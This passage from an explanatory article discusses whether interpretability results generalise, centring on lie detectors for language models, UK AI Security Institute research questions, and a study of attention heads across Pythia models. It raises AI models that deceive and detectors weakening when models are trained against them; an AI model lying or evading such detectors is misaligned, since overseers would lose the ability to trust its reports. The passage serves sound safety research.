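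These results count against the idea that only causally grounded findings can predict behaviour on new data, but causal evidence can still help. Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which features with a causal role on familiar data predicted errors on new data better than features without one. The bracket study also had advantages that are rare in practice. The researchers knew the possible rules in advance and could train hundreds of models to find out which patterns went with which rule. A developer with one large model doesn't have a set of models to compare in this way.

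*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) proposes judging interpretability claims by whether they predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change its behaviour.

### Lie detection beyond its original context

The procedure above is hard to apply to lie detection. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Interpretability*, asks how researchers can argue that techniques developed in one context, or on current models, will work on future ones. A random sample of deployment conversations is of little help if nobody can label the lies in it, and researchers can't sample conversations from a model that doesn't exist yet.

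The institute asks whether there are universal lying mechanisms that an advanced model needs in order to deceive anyone. To say that there are is a use claim. If it were true, we would have a reason to expect a detector that reliably read such a mechanism to work on new kinds of lies. Good test scores on old lies do not give us that reason. The institute also asks whether detectors track what the model believes or what it thinks the user believes. We cannot tell which from a dataset in which the two always match, which is the problem that Joshi and colleagues describe. A third question is how much less effective detectors become when developers train models against them, deliberately or by accident.

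A finding may also carry over to a new model in some respects but not in others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding word or word fragment. He compared four sizes of the language model Pythia, each trained with nine random seeds. The heads appeared at about the same stage of training in all of them, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied much more. Even if a new model has the same mechanism, researchers may therefore have to find it again and fit a new detector to it, which requires examples of lies by the new model.
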